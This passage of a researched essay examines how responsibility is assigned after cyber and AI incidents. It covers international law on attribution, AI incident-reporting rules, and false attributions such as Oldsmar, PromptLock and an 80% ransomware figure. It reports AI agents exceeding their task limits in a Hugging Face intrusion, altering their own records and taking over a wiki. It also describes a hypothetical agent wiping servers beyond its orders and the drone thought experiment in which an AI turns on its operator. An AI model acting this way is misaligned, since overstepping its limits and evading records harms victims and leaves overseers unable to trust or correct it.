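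But Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear instruction to watch the road and several seconds to act. Elish's idea is most persuasive when the person could not have prevented the harm, and it becomes an excuse if it is applied to everyone who works with a machine. To tell whether it applies, an investigator can ask what the person could see, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to stop. The Air France pilots had unreliable information and only minutes to make sense of it. Vasquez had enough information, time and authority, though she may not have been able to stay alert alone for hours.

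The analyst in the ship case probably had more control than any of them, since nothing in the reports suggests that the analyst had to answer within seconds. That is a reason to hold the analyst partly responsible. The Straits Times' one-line summary of its article goes further and says that an analyst "had mistakenly identified" the cargo, while the article itself says that the chatbot did.

Responsibility also extends to the people above the analyst. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers a different failure, in which the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. The article quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work. He said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could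 hardly find people to fill the jobs. If the unit that handled the ship report was similarly short of experienced reviewers, disciplining the analyst would do little to prevent the next false report.

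## What do existing laws require before an accusation or an incident report?

Accusing someone in public and notifying a regulator are legally different acts. A government that blames another state for a cyberattack can usually keep its evidence secret, and it faces serious legal risk only if it retaliates. An AI company that must notify a regulator may have only days to do so, often before anyone knows the cause, but its notice is not a finding of blame.

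### Accusing another state

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed in a report to the United Nations that accusations that a state organised and carried out wrongful acts "should be substantiated" (UN GGE, 2015). The report doesn't explain how strong the evidence should be or who should see it. It adds that an attack's origin in a state's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute the attack to that state. The same caution makes sense when an attack involves an AI model, since anyone can download an open-weight model from a Chinese company.

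Governments have not read the 2015 statement as requiring them to publish evidence. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, lists 11 states that deny having such a duty, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Germany says there is generally no duty even when a state retaliates, though it supports the statement and thinks accusers should provide "information and reasoning". Russia comes closest to the opposite view. According to GCSP, it said in 2021 that states should not publicly blame one another without supplying technical evidence. Russia is often accused, so it would benefit from such a rule. The American legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr has also proposed one.

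Some governments say how sure they should be before they accuse anyone. Germany calls for "a sufficient level of confidence", and Estonia asks for what is reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil says the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks does not justify a lower standard. None of them gives a percentage, so two governments could follow the same policy and still disagree about whether a 67% probability was enough.

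These rules bind states, but a company that accuses a named person or firm risks being sued for defamation. In England, a defendant who relies on the truth of an accusation has to prove it, while in the United States the person suing usually has to prove it false. Burnham did not face this risk in November, because parliamentary privilege protects what a minister tells a committee.

### How much proof would a court want?

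International courts have no single standard of proof. GCSP describes four that scholars have observed in use.

| Standard | What the evidence must do |
|---|---|
| Prima facie | Support the claim unless the other side rebuts it |
| Preponderance of evidence | Outweigh the opposing evidence |
| Clear and convincing | Make the claim highly probable |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no room for rational doubt |

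The more serious the accusation, the more proof a court is likely to require. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence in its 2007 judgment, which is close to the top standard. If a court accepted the hospital investigators' guess about how common such attacks are, their 67% would satisfy the second standard but probably not the third.

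The accuser normally has to supply the proof. Some writers want to reverse this for cyberattacks. The state whose networks launched an attack would then have to show it was not responsible, because it can examine the machines. The GCSP report found no such reversal in current law. A similar argument could be made about AI companies, which hold logs that their accusers can't see.

The GCSP report describes a disagreement between its European and Chinese contributors about whether any standard of evidence applies outside a courtroom. The Europeans say international law doesn't set one. The Chinese contributors think a state should meet some threshold before it retaliates, but they are unsure whether anyone can define it. The prevailing view is that a more severe planned response requires stronger evidence.

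The two teams also disagree about evidence that a state obtained illegally, for example by breaking into foreign networks. The Chinese team would not allow a public attribution to rest on such evidence, while the European team would allow it but still hold the state responsible for the break-in. The International Court of Justice took an approach similar to the European team's in 1949, when it condemned Britain for sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission but relied on what the sweep had found.

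### When a state retaliates

Some responses, such as expelling diplomats or cutting voluntary aid, need no legal justification because they are unfriendly but normally break no obligation. If the accusation behind them is wrong, the state may lose credibility but has not necessarily broken international law.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful as a response to that state's own wrongdoing. Disabling a foreign government's servers to make it stop an attack could be one. The UN International Law Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures* sets out the main conditions. The response must be proportionate, avoid force, target only the responsible state, and be reversible as far as possible. Its aim must be to stop the wrongdoing or obtain reparation, not to punish. The injured state should first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

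According to the commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own judgement "does so at its own risk". CCDCOE says more strongly that a state that acts against the wrong target acts unlawfully even if its attribution was reasonable. In the days after the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, the forged header made North Korea look guilty. On that view, a government that had disabled North Korean servers because of the header would have broken the law.

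The law therefore does more to penalise mistaken retaliation than to prevent poorly supported accusations. This may make governments cautious about countermeasures, but it gives ministers little legal reason to be careful about the accusations they make in press conferences.

### When an agent goes beyond its orders

Because a state can act only through people and organisations, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out whose actions count as the state's. Governments accept most of these articles as binding custom. Two of the rules give very different results when someone exceeds their orders.

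- The actions of a state organ, such as an army or intelligence agency, count as the state's even if they break its instructions. GCSP gives the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission.
- The actions of private hackers count as the state's if they were following its instructions or were under its direction or control. If the hackers go beyond their instructions, the excess generally doesn't count.

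Under the majority view, "control" means control of the particular operation from start to finish. Funding hackers, giving them tools or tolerating them is not enough. When Anthropic called GTG-1002 "state-sponsored", it made a weaker claim than a lawyer would need to hold China responsible.

Suppose a military unit sends an AI agent to copy documents from a foreign ministry, and the agent wipes the ministry's servers. If an officer had done this, the state would be responsible even though the officer exceeded orders. But the agent is neither an officer nor a state organ. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), by Rohit Gupta, argues that the rule on exceeding orders covers the commander who approved the system, not the system itself. For present systems, he thinks the state's responsibility can follow from the human decisions to deploy and use them.

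*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* similarly treats deployment as the state's act and relies on a record of who configured and activated the system. This avoids the question of whether software can disobey. But the attacking state holds the record, so the victim may never see it.

Responsibility is harder to establish when a government uses a private contractor. If a government tells a hacking firm to steal documents and the firm's AI agent wipes the servers, the government can say it never ordered the destruction. The victim would need evidence that the orders were broad enough to cover it, or that officials controlled the operation. Whether the agent improvised therefore matters much more if contractors launched it than if soldiers did. This gives a government that wants to avoid responsibility a reason to hire contractors and keep its instructions narrow.

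As a fallback, Gupta relies on a state's duty to prevent harm from its territory or from activities it controls. Showing a breach of this duty would not require proof that officials ordered anything. But the duty requires only reasonable care, and a government could argue that nobody foresaw what the agent would do. He also notes that the rule on cross-border harm was developed mainly for physical damage, so its application to cyberattacks is unsettled.

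Foreseeability matters for causation too. Gupta says that factual causation is not a basis for state responsibility, while International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) says international law increasingly relies on it. Both can be right, because a state can break an obligation without causing damage, but a victim seeking compensation has to connect the breach to its losses. Besides the but-for test, the blog describes a test of whether the harm was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a government would find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen an agent exceeding its task.

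Most of these requirements are old rules applied to a new tool. Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop about AI in military cyber operations, which concluded that AI does not change these operations in a fundamental way that would challenge existing law. Some participants were less sure, because the technology is changing quickly and attacks may become too numerous for states to handle.

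### Telling a regulator

Incident-reporting laws require companies to report an event before the investigation is finished, because regulators can't investigate one they haven't heard about.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in medicine, hiring and critical infrastructure. Their providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with the system "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, they must report as soon as they suspect a link. The first report may be incomplete, but it is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

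In December 2026, however, Article 73 probably has little practical effect. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, that delays the main duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that some rules will not apply until 2028. Article 73 is not in the delayed chapter, so it has formally applied since August. But that chapter contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and until those apply, it is hard to say which companies must file a report.

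Article 55 already imposes a separate duty on providers of the largest general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

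Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only a few kinds of incident qualify. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face intrusion did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this provision applies.

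New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Under the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began once a developer had facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident had happened. When the governor signed it that December, her office described the period as starting from "determining" that one had happened. A company could hold a reasonable belief for weeks before determining that an incident had happened, so what starts the deadline may matter more than its length.

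### Was the system on?

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, avoids most of these arguments. Under an order it issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds before impact. They don't have to decide whether the system contributed. The data can therefore include a crash in which a speeding car rear-ends a driverless taxi waiting at a red light. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact.

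| Rule | Connection with AI that triggers a report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Causal link to a serious incident, or its reasonable likelihood | 2 to 15 days | Probably little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a very capable general-purpose model | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
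| California, SB 53 | A listed incident, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| NHTSA order | System in use within 30 seconds of the crash | 5 days for serious crashes, under the 2025 revision | Issued in 2021, revised in 2025 |

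NHTSA's reporting trigger is easy to apply because the car's own data usually show whether the system was on. A similar rule for AI agents would have been useful after the Amazon outage, because Amazon would have had to report the event even while insisting that the cause was "not AI". The drawback is that such a rule produces many reports about events in which the system did nothing wrong.

These laws can allow reports based on weak evidence because a report starts an inquiry. If the report is wrong, the company can correct it and the regulator has lost some time, whereas a public accusation is much harder to take back.

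The EU's code of practice states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026) quotes this in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, which discusses a report that OpenAI filed with the European Commission after its agents took over a little-used German wiki. He doubts that the event met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody had died and no critical infrastructure had failed. The Commission confirmed the report on 7 September and said it was examining it, but did not say when it had arrived or which rule it came under. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

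### When a report becomes a headline

NHTSA's first release of crash data, in June 2022, showed how easily people can mistake such reports for findings. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of the cars were Teslas. The New York Times said in its headline that Autopilot and similar systems were "linked to" hundreds of crashes. That was true if "linked" meant that the systems had been on, but many readers probably thought it meant that the systems had caused the crashes.

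The totals also couldn't show whose system was more dangerous. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company wirelessly, while some other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so a company that monitored its cars less closely would have looked safer. Tesla also had many cars on the road with the system, and the data didn't include how far each company's cars had driven with their systems on. NHTSA's head, Steven Cliff, warned against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone.

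If the public treats every report as an admission of fault, companies will have a reason to interpret the reporting rules narrowly or avoid collecting the data. California reduces this risk by exempting the reports it receives from public-records requests and publishing only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes the companies' names. Secrecy makes candid reports more likely but prevents outsiders from checking them, which was the main complaint about GTG-1002.

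Journalists can avoid the problem by saying who reported what and whether anyone has investigated it. In the wiki case, they could accurately write in September that OpenAI had reported an event involving its agents and that the Commission was examining it. A headline saying that the agents had caused a "serious incident" would have presented the name of a form as a finding.

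## How do early or politically convenient attributions distort threat assessment?

A threat assessment is a judgement of who is likely to attack, how, and how often. Analysts base it largely on past incidents, so a wrong attribution can keep influencing budgets and policy after its author has withdrawn it. Wrong attributions of attacks on public utilities had this effect well before anyone blamed AI agents for such attacks.

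| Case | First claim | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois water pump | 10 November 2011: an intruder in Russia made it burn out | 23 November 2011: investigators found no evidence of an intrusion |
| Oldsmar water plant | 8 February 2021: an intruder raised a chemical to a dangerous level | 11 April 2023: the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion |
| US Air Force drone | May 2023: it attacked its operator in a simulation | 2 June 2023: it was a thought experiment |
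| "80% of ransomware" | 10 April 2025: AI drives 80% of attacks | Early November 2025: MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper |
| PromptLock | 26 August 2025: it is the first known AI-powered ransomware | 3 September 2025: its discoverers acknowledged a university prototype |

### A login from Russia

On 8 November 2011, a repairman working on a failed pump at an Illinois water district found a login from a Russian internet address in the control system's records. Next to it was the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. According to Fox News' *The Russian water pump hack that wasn't*, the information went to the Environmental Protection Agency and then to a state "fusion centre", where government agencies pool intelligence. On 10 November, the centre reported that someone in Russia had broken in and switched the system on and off until the pump burned out, and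 the report soon leaked.

The login was Mimlitz's own. Associated Press (2011) reported that he had logged in while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011) quotes him as saying he could have cleared the matter up "with just one phone call". ICS-CERT, the federal team for industrial control systems, learned of the report on 16 November and sent investigators to the site. A week later, it published *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), which states that neither ICS-CERT nor the FBI found evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia.

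The fusion centre drew two unsupported conclusions from one accurate fact: that a stranger had used the account, and that a login in June had broken a pump in November. An investigator could easily make the second mistake about an AI agent. If the hospital's backup agent logs in every night, a login shortly before the files were encrypted is very weak evidence that the agent encrypted them.

The correction came within two weeks, but a Senate investigation described by RFE/RL found that the fusion centre and the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office kept spreading the report after the FBI had found it baseless. According to ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*, the intelligence office sent the false information to Congress. The office defended itself by saying that it did not judge the quality of such information. It counted the report as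 a success because the report had generated "interest", a measure on which a false report could easily score higher than a true one.

### Who touched the lye?

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported seeing the cursor move by itself and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He changed it back at once. Three days later, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced an unlawful intrusion and spoke of "a bad actor". The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said alarms would have warned staff in time even if the operator had noticed nothing, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021).

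Some people were cautious from the start. Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?* (2021) noted the day after the news conference that nobody had yet corroborated the officials' claims. The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves utilities, suggested a typing error. Someone may have meant to change 100 to 111 and left the old zeros in place, which would produce exactly 11,100. But on 11 February, according to The Washington Times, the FBI and other federal agencies blamed "unidentified cyber actors" in a statement.

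Two years later, Braithwaite called the incident a "non-event". CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* quotes him as saying the FBI had found no evidence of outside access, and that the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it by "banging on his keyboard". The FBI's own statement was weaker, saying only that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that the sheriff's office still considered its investigation open.

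The headline "never happened" is therefore also too strong. Braithwaite's version is also a public attribution, and it blames an employee on evidence that Braithwaite did not produce. A typing error would explain the number, but not why the operator described someone else moving the cursor, unless he was mistaken or covering up his own error.

By then the first version had become a reference case. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) lists six techniques that "the adversary" used and 23 signs that staff might have noticed. It says the adversary "very likely" got in through weak security such as shared passwords, though nobody had established that there was an intruder. The laboratory compiled all of this from public sources, so its report adds no independent evidence of an attack. Yet a reader who found the sheriff's statement, the news coverage and a government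 laboratory's technical analysis might reasonably think three investigations had agreed. According to the laboratory's page, nobody has updated the report since, and no further funding has been approved.

Oldsmar also influenced policy. In April 2022, Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, cited it at a budget hearing to support a $1 billion grant programme for state and local cybersecurity. An EPA official mentioned it in March 2023 when announcing new rules for water utilities.

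It is less clear that the money was misspent. The plant did have remote-access software and an outdated version of Windows, and grants to fix such weaknesses may be worthwhile whether or not anyone exploited them. But an official who blames an intruder will pay for better passwords, while one who suspects a typing error will pay for a control that rejects extreme doses. That control would also have stopped an intruder using the same screen, so a mistaken attribution can lead officials to overlook a cheap defence against both threats.

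### Eighty percent of what?

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) contains the much-quoted claim that AI "drives 80%" of ransomware attacks. The figure comes from attributing 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

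The researchers arrived at the figure of 2,272 by labelling eight ransomware groups as users of AI and counting all their attacks. They did not examine whether AI played a part in any particular attack. Under this method, all of a group's attacks could count as AI-driven if one member had once asked a chatbot to improve an email.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. LockBit accounts for 815 attacks, more than a third of the total, and the source cited for its label is a CISA advisory. Kevin Beaumont, a critic of Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, objected that CISA's reports on these groups never mentioned AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the source is a web page with a title describing the group as "poised" to use AI in 2025, but the attacks took place in 2024. FunkSec's label has more support because the security firm Check Point had written about the group's use of AI, but FunkSec carried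 out only 74 of the attacks.

The denominator is wrong as well. A later table gives yearly attacks for ten groups, and their 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's "total recorded ransomware events". That total therefore appears to leave out every attack by anyone else. The 80.83% is the share of the ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out. The table's heading calls all ten groups "AI-associated", so the same method could have produced 100%.

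Elsewhere, the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both date from 2017 and, like the Morris worm, spread quickly without any AI agent.

The number spread without these details. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on a trade site on 11 September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the number "isn't theoretical" and came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Rosenquist (2025) put it in the headline of a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, which a second site republished. Each repetition made the claim easier to find and gave it another apparent source.

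Evidence with a common origin should count only once, as with the signs of an agent in Sysdig's May case. A government analyst who treats three articles based on one paper as separate findings will be far too confident, so the first thing to check is where each article's number came from.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper by early November, after criticism from Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. These changes did not automatically correct the articles that had quoted the figure.

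Safe Security had a commercial interest in the result, and Beaumont complained that the company sold an AI product as a defence against this threat. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that incident responders mostly see attackers get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment at the edge of a network. If a hospital reads the 80% figure and buys a product to detect AI attacks, but leaves its remote-access server without updates for another year, it is probably less safe than one that never saw the paper.

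### Possible attacks, counted as real ones

On 26 August 2025, the security firm ESET announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Its researchers had found the program, PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. PromptLock did use AI, and it worked by sending fixed prompts to a freely available OpenAI model, which wrote small scripts to search, copy and encrypt a victim's files.

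ESET (2025) also said that nobody had seen PromptLock used in an attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. That was a good assessment of the evidence, but the company's press release put the "first-ever" claim in the headline and the qualification further down. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national cyber response team, repeated the "first-ever" claim on 28 August.

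Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, and his colleagues had built the program to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), says that a model could do so under controlled conditions, but that the prototype could not spread to other machines or survive on an infected one, and had no advanced way of hiding. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the prototype would not work outside a laboratory. ESET updated its announcement on 3 September and maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

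The term "ransomware" is defensible if it means a kind of program, but misleading if readers take it to mean a crime. ESET had excellent evidence that AI was involved, since it could read the prompts and identify the model, but there was no victim, no harm and no criminal to find.

The prototype has nevertheless entered a public record of AI incidents. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is an entry in a monitor that collects both incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). The entry correctly says that nobody used the program maliciously, but anyone who counts the monitor's entries to chart AI attacks will include a university experiment unless they first separate the hazards.

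The story of the Air Force drone had even less evidence behind it. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a London summit that *US military AI drone simulation kills operator* dates to 23 and 24 May 2023. He described a simulation in which a drone had to destroy missile sites and a human operator sometimes told it to stop. In his account, the drone "killed" the operator for interfering and, once trained not to, attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

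The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the event, published Hamilton's account, and articles such as The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* followed. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that on 2 June the society added a note in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force said it had never run such a simulation.

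People had reason to believe the colonel, because his job would have given him access to such a test. But he had offered no date, report or system name, so the attribution rested entirely on his position. He later said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents ignored the limits of their task, makes that argument look better now than it did in 2023. But an analyst who counts the drone story as an earlier example of the same problem will date the problem three years too early.

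### A rising trend with no rise in attacks

A few false attributions to AI matter most when true cases are rare. In a hypothetical example, a national agency reviews 1,000 serious intrusions a year, and AI agents carried out five of them in 2024 and five in 2025. In 2024, investigators identify all five and wrongly blame an agent for one other intrusion. Then an AI attack makes the news, investigators start looking for agents in every case, and in 2025 they wrongly blame agents for ten intrusions.

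| True agent attacks each year | Counted in 2024 | Counted in 2025 | Apparent growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 150% | 0% |
| 200 | 200 + 1 = 201 | 200 + 10 = 210 | 4% | 0% |

Although the investigators are right about 99% of the intrusions in 2025, their ten mistakes could still lead the agency to announce that AI attacks had more than doubled. The same ten mistakes would barely affect the trend if there were 200 true cases a year. A false trend can also reinforce itself, because a minister who sees growth of 150% may tell investigators to look harder for AI, and they will then attribute more intrusions to it, some correctly and some not.

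Retractions don't fully correct such a series unless someone also removes the retracted cases from it. The agency also can't correct it by subtracting a fixed error rate, because the error rate changed between the two years and that change produced the trend.

### Why governments name some attackers and not others

Accurate accusations can also distort threat assessment if governments choose which ones to make. Egloff (2019), in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia*, describes publicising what other political actors want to keep secret as a political act. He separates the process that leads a government to an attribution from what happens after it goes public. Investigators can do sound work in reaching an attribution and still have no influence over whether, when or how ministers announce it.

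Egloff and Smeets describe the decision to go public as a trade-off. A government needs to understand the operation and who was behind it, but it also considers the geopolitical situation, its allies' actions and the legal context. These political and legal considerations are legitimate, but they don't bear on whether the accusation is true. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about when the evidence became good enough from the timing of an announcement.

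Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, notes that states typically attribute operations to their adversaries, and argues that they should therefore explain and justify their accusations. Suppose a government has privately solved 20 cases, ten carried out by rival states and ten by criminals or friendly states. If it publicly attributes eight of the first group and two of the second, every accusation is correct, but rivals account for 80% of the public record and only half of the cases it solved. The record of AI misuse has a similar bias, because most known cases come from companies that search their logs and publish what they find, while misuse of a model on private hardware may never be seen.

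Political tension also affects which explanation people consider first. In late December 2016, while the US government was accusing Russia of interfering in the presidential election, The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. Fortune (2017) reports that US officials had apparently tipped off the newspaper before investigators had established what had happened. Investigators later found a common criminal program on one employee's laptop, probably unconnected with the Russian campaign. As in Illinois, Russia was a believable suspect because it had attacked other targets, but that history only affects how likely Russian involvement seemed before anyone examined the evidence from the incident.

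Blaming AI can be politically convenient even when no foreign enemy is named, because it may support a request for money or a new law, or make a failure seem beyond anyone's control. Romania's Constitutional Court cited AI among its reasons for annulling an election but did not identify anything that AI had made. Convenience is a reason to ask whether officials would have accepted the same evidence if it had pointed to an ally or to their own security failures. A convenient claim may still be true, since a government that really has suffered an AI attack will also want money for defences.

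Survey experiments suggest that the public accepts weaker evidence for blaming a rival than for blaming an ally. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) presented 2,025 Americans with hypothetical attacks and varied how certain the attribution was. Support for retaliation generally fell when attribution was less certain, but people were more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals. A government with weak evidence therefore risks less politically by accusing a rival. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that agreement between Democrats and Republicans about who was responsible increased support for a range of responses.

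Both experiments concern how people react to a conclusion and to the certainty or agreement behind it. They don't show whether publishing server addresses or log excerpts would change anyone's mind. The public does seem to notice when officials mention uncertainty, so there seems to be some point in stating likelihood to a general audience. Shandler also said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that voters "won't write a blank check" for retaliation.

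### The cost of too much doubt

Disbelieving every claim that AI did something until the proof is complete would also distort threat assessment, in a way that is harder to notice. A wrong accusation tends to attract critics and sometimes a correction, but when investigators file an AI agent's attack as ordinary ransomware, nobody complains and nothing gets retracted. We therefore can't judge from the famous mistakes which error is more common.

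Beaumont's criticism of the 80% paper was right, but he also wrote in 2025 that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". His evidence was about how attackers got in. An AI agent can use a stolen password as well as a person can, so records of stolen passwords could not rule out that a model ran the rest of the attack. In 2026, Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware case with good evidence of an agent, and CISA reported "numerous" intrusions involving agent-based tools. Raz had warned that real attackers were probably developing something like his prototype, and the embarrassment over PromptLock was a poor reason to ignore that warning.

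Later cases also weakened the argument of critics of the GTG-1002 report who doubted that attackers could get a model to do such work. OpenAI missed a warning in June 2026, which did more harm because its staff could have paused the tests without proof that the agents had attacked another company.

Past false alarms also make it easier to dismiss true ones. When attackers struck water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, anyone who remembered Illinois and Oldsmar had a reason to be sceptical. But WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reports that state officials and others familiar with the incidents judged it "likely" that Iranian state-sponsored hackers were responsible, though they did not name a group. CISA had been warning since April about Iran-linked hackers who targeted the same kind of industrial controller.

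That claim is more careful and more credible than the one the sheriff made in 2021, although the earlier warnings could also have led people to suspect Iran first.

General doubt also helps people with something to hide, as research on the liar's dividend has shown for politicians who deny real scandals. A company whose agent caused an accident could point to PromptLock and the drone and suggest that blaming its agent is another AI panic.

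Requiring too much evidence can hide a real trend as easily as requiring too little can create a false one. Suppose that the number of attacks actually carried out by AI agents, among the agency's 1,000 intrusions, doubles from five to ten. In the first year, investigators confirm four of the five. After an embarrassing retraction, they start to require a confession or developer logs before they blame an agent. They then confirm only four of the ten, so the agency reports no increase.

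Missed AI attacks and false attributions can cancel out in the total. If an agency counts four of ten real AI attacks and wrongly adds six other incidents, it will report the correct number. But more than half of the cases its analysts study to learn how agents behave will be the work of people and scripts.

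## What standard of evidence should officials and companies meet before they speak?

People who have proposed standards of evidence disagree about whether a false accusation or a missed attack is worse. They also disagree about how much of the evidence a speaker must show. This is a separate question because a speaker can be nearly certain and still be unable to say why.

### Enough evidence for others to check

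Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, makes the best-developed proposal. She would let a government stay silent about an attack. But if a government publicly accuses another state, she thinks international law should require it to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the accusation. They could repeat the analysis or combine the published evidence with their own.

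Her model is Mandiant's report on the Chinese army unit, which had technical appendices that other firms could use. Another good example is how CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee. Several other firms confirmed this by analysing the malware and building on internet addresses that CrowdStrike had provided.

Eichensehr compares her standard to a "verifiable preponderance" of the evidence. The accusation only has to be more likely true than false, but outsiders must be able to verify it, which is a harder requirement to meet. She expects accusers to work more carefully if they have to show how they reached their conclusions. She also points out that "trust us" persuades only friends. In February 2020, for example, the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia while admitting that it did not have the primary forensic evidence. It said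 it had no reason to doubt its allies, but countries outside the alliance might well have had such a reason.

The proposal needs some adapting for AI, because server addresses and malware samples don't show whether a person approved each step. A claim that an AI acted on its own can be checked only if the speaker publishes parts of the session records or lets an outsider read them.

A company that isn't ready to do either could publish a hash of its logs on the first day. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but a reviewer who sees the logs months later can use it to confirm that nobody has changed them since. It can't show that the logs were accurate or complete to begin with.

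### Secrets and delays

Governments object that publishing evidence can expose an informant or a tapped network. The FBI gave this reason in December 2014, when it blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures and published little evidence. Many experts doubted that North Korea was responsible. In January 2015, the FBI's director added that the hackers had mistakenly revealed internet addresses that only North Korea used. The bureau could evidently have said more in December.

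Eichensehr replies that a government can stay silent when keeping a secret matters more than making the accusation. She adds that detailed US indictments show how much officials can disclose, and that private firms' findings can often replace classified ones. This works well in many cases, but it doesn't help a government whose best evidence comes from a spy inside the foreign agency. That government may be more certain than any security firm but able to disclose much less evidence. Under her rule it would have to stay silent, while a government that was only 51% certain could make an accusation because it had server logs to publish.

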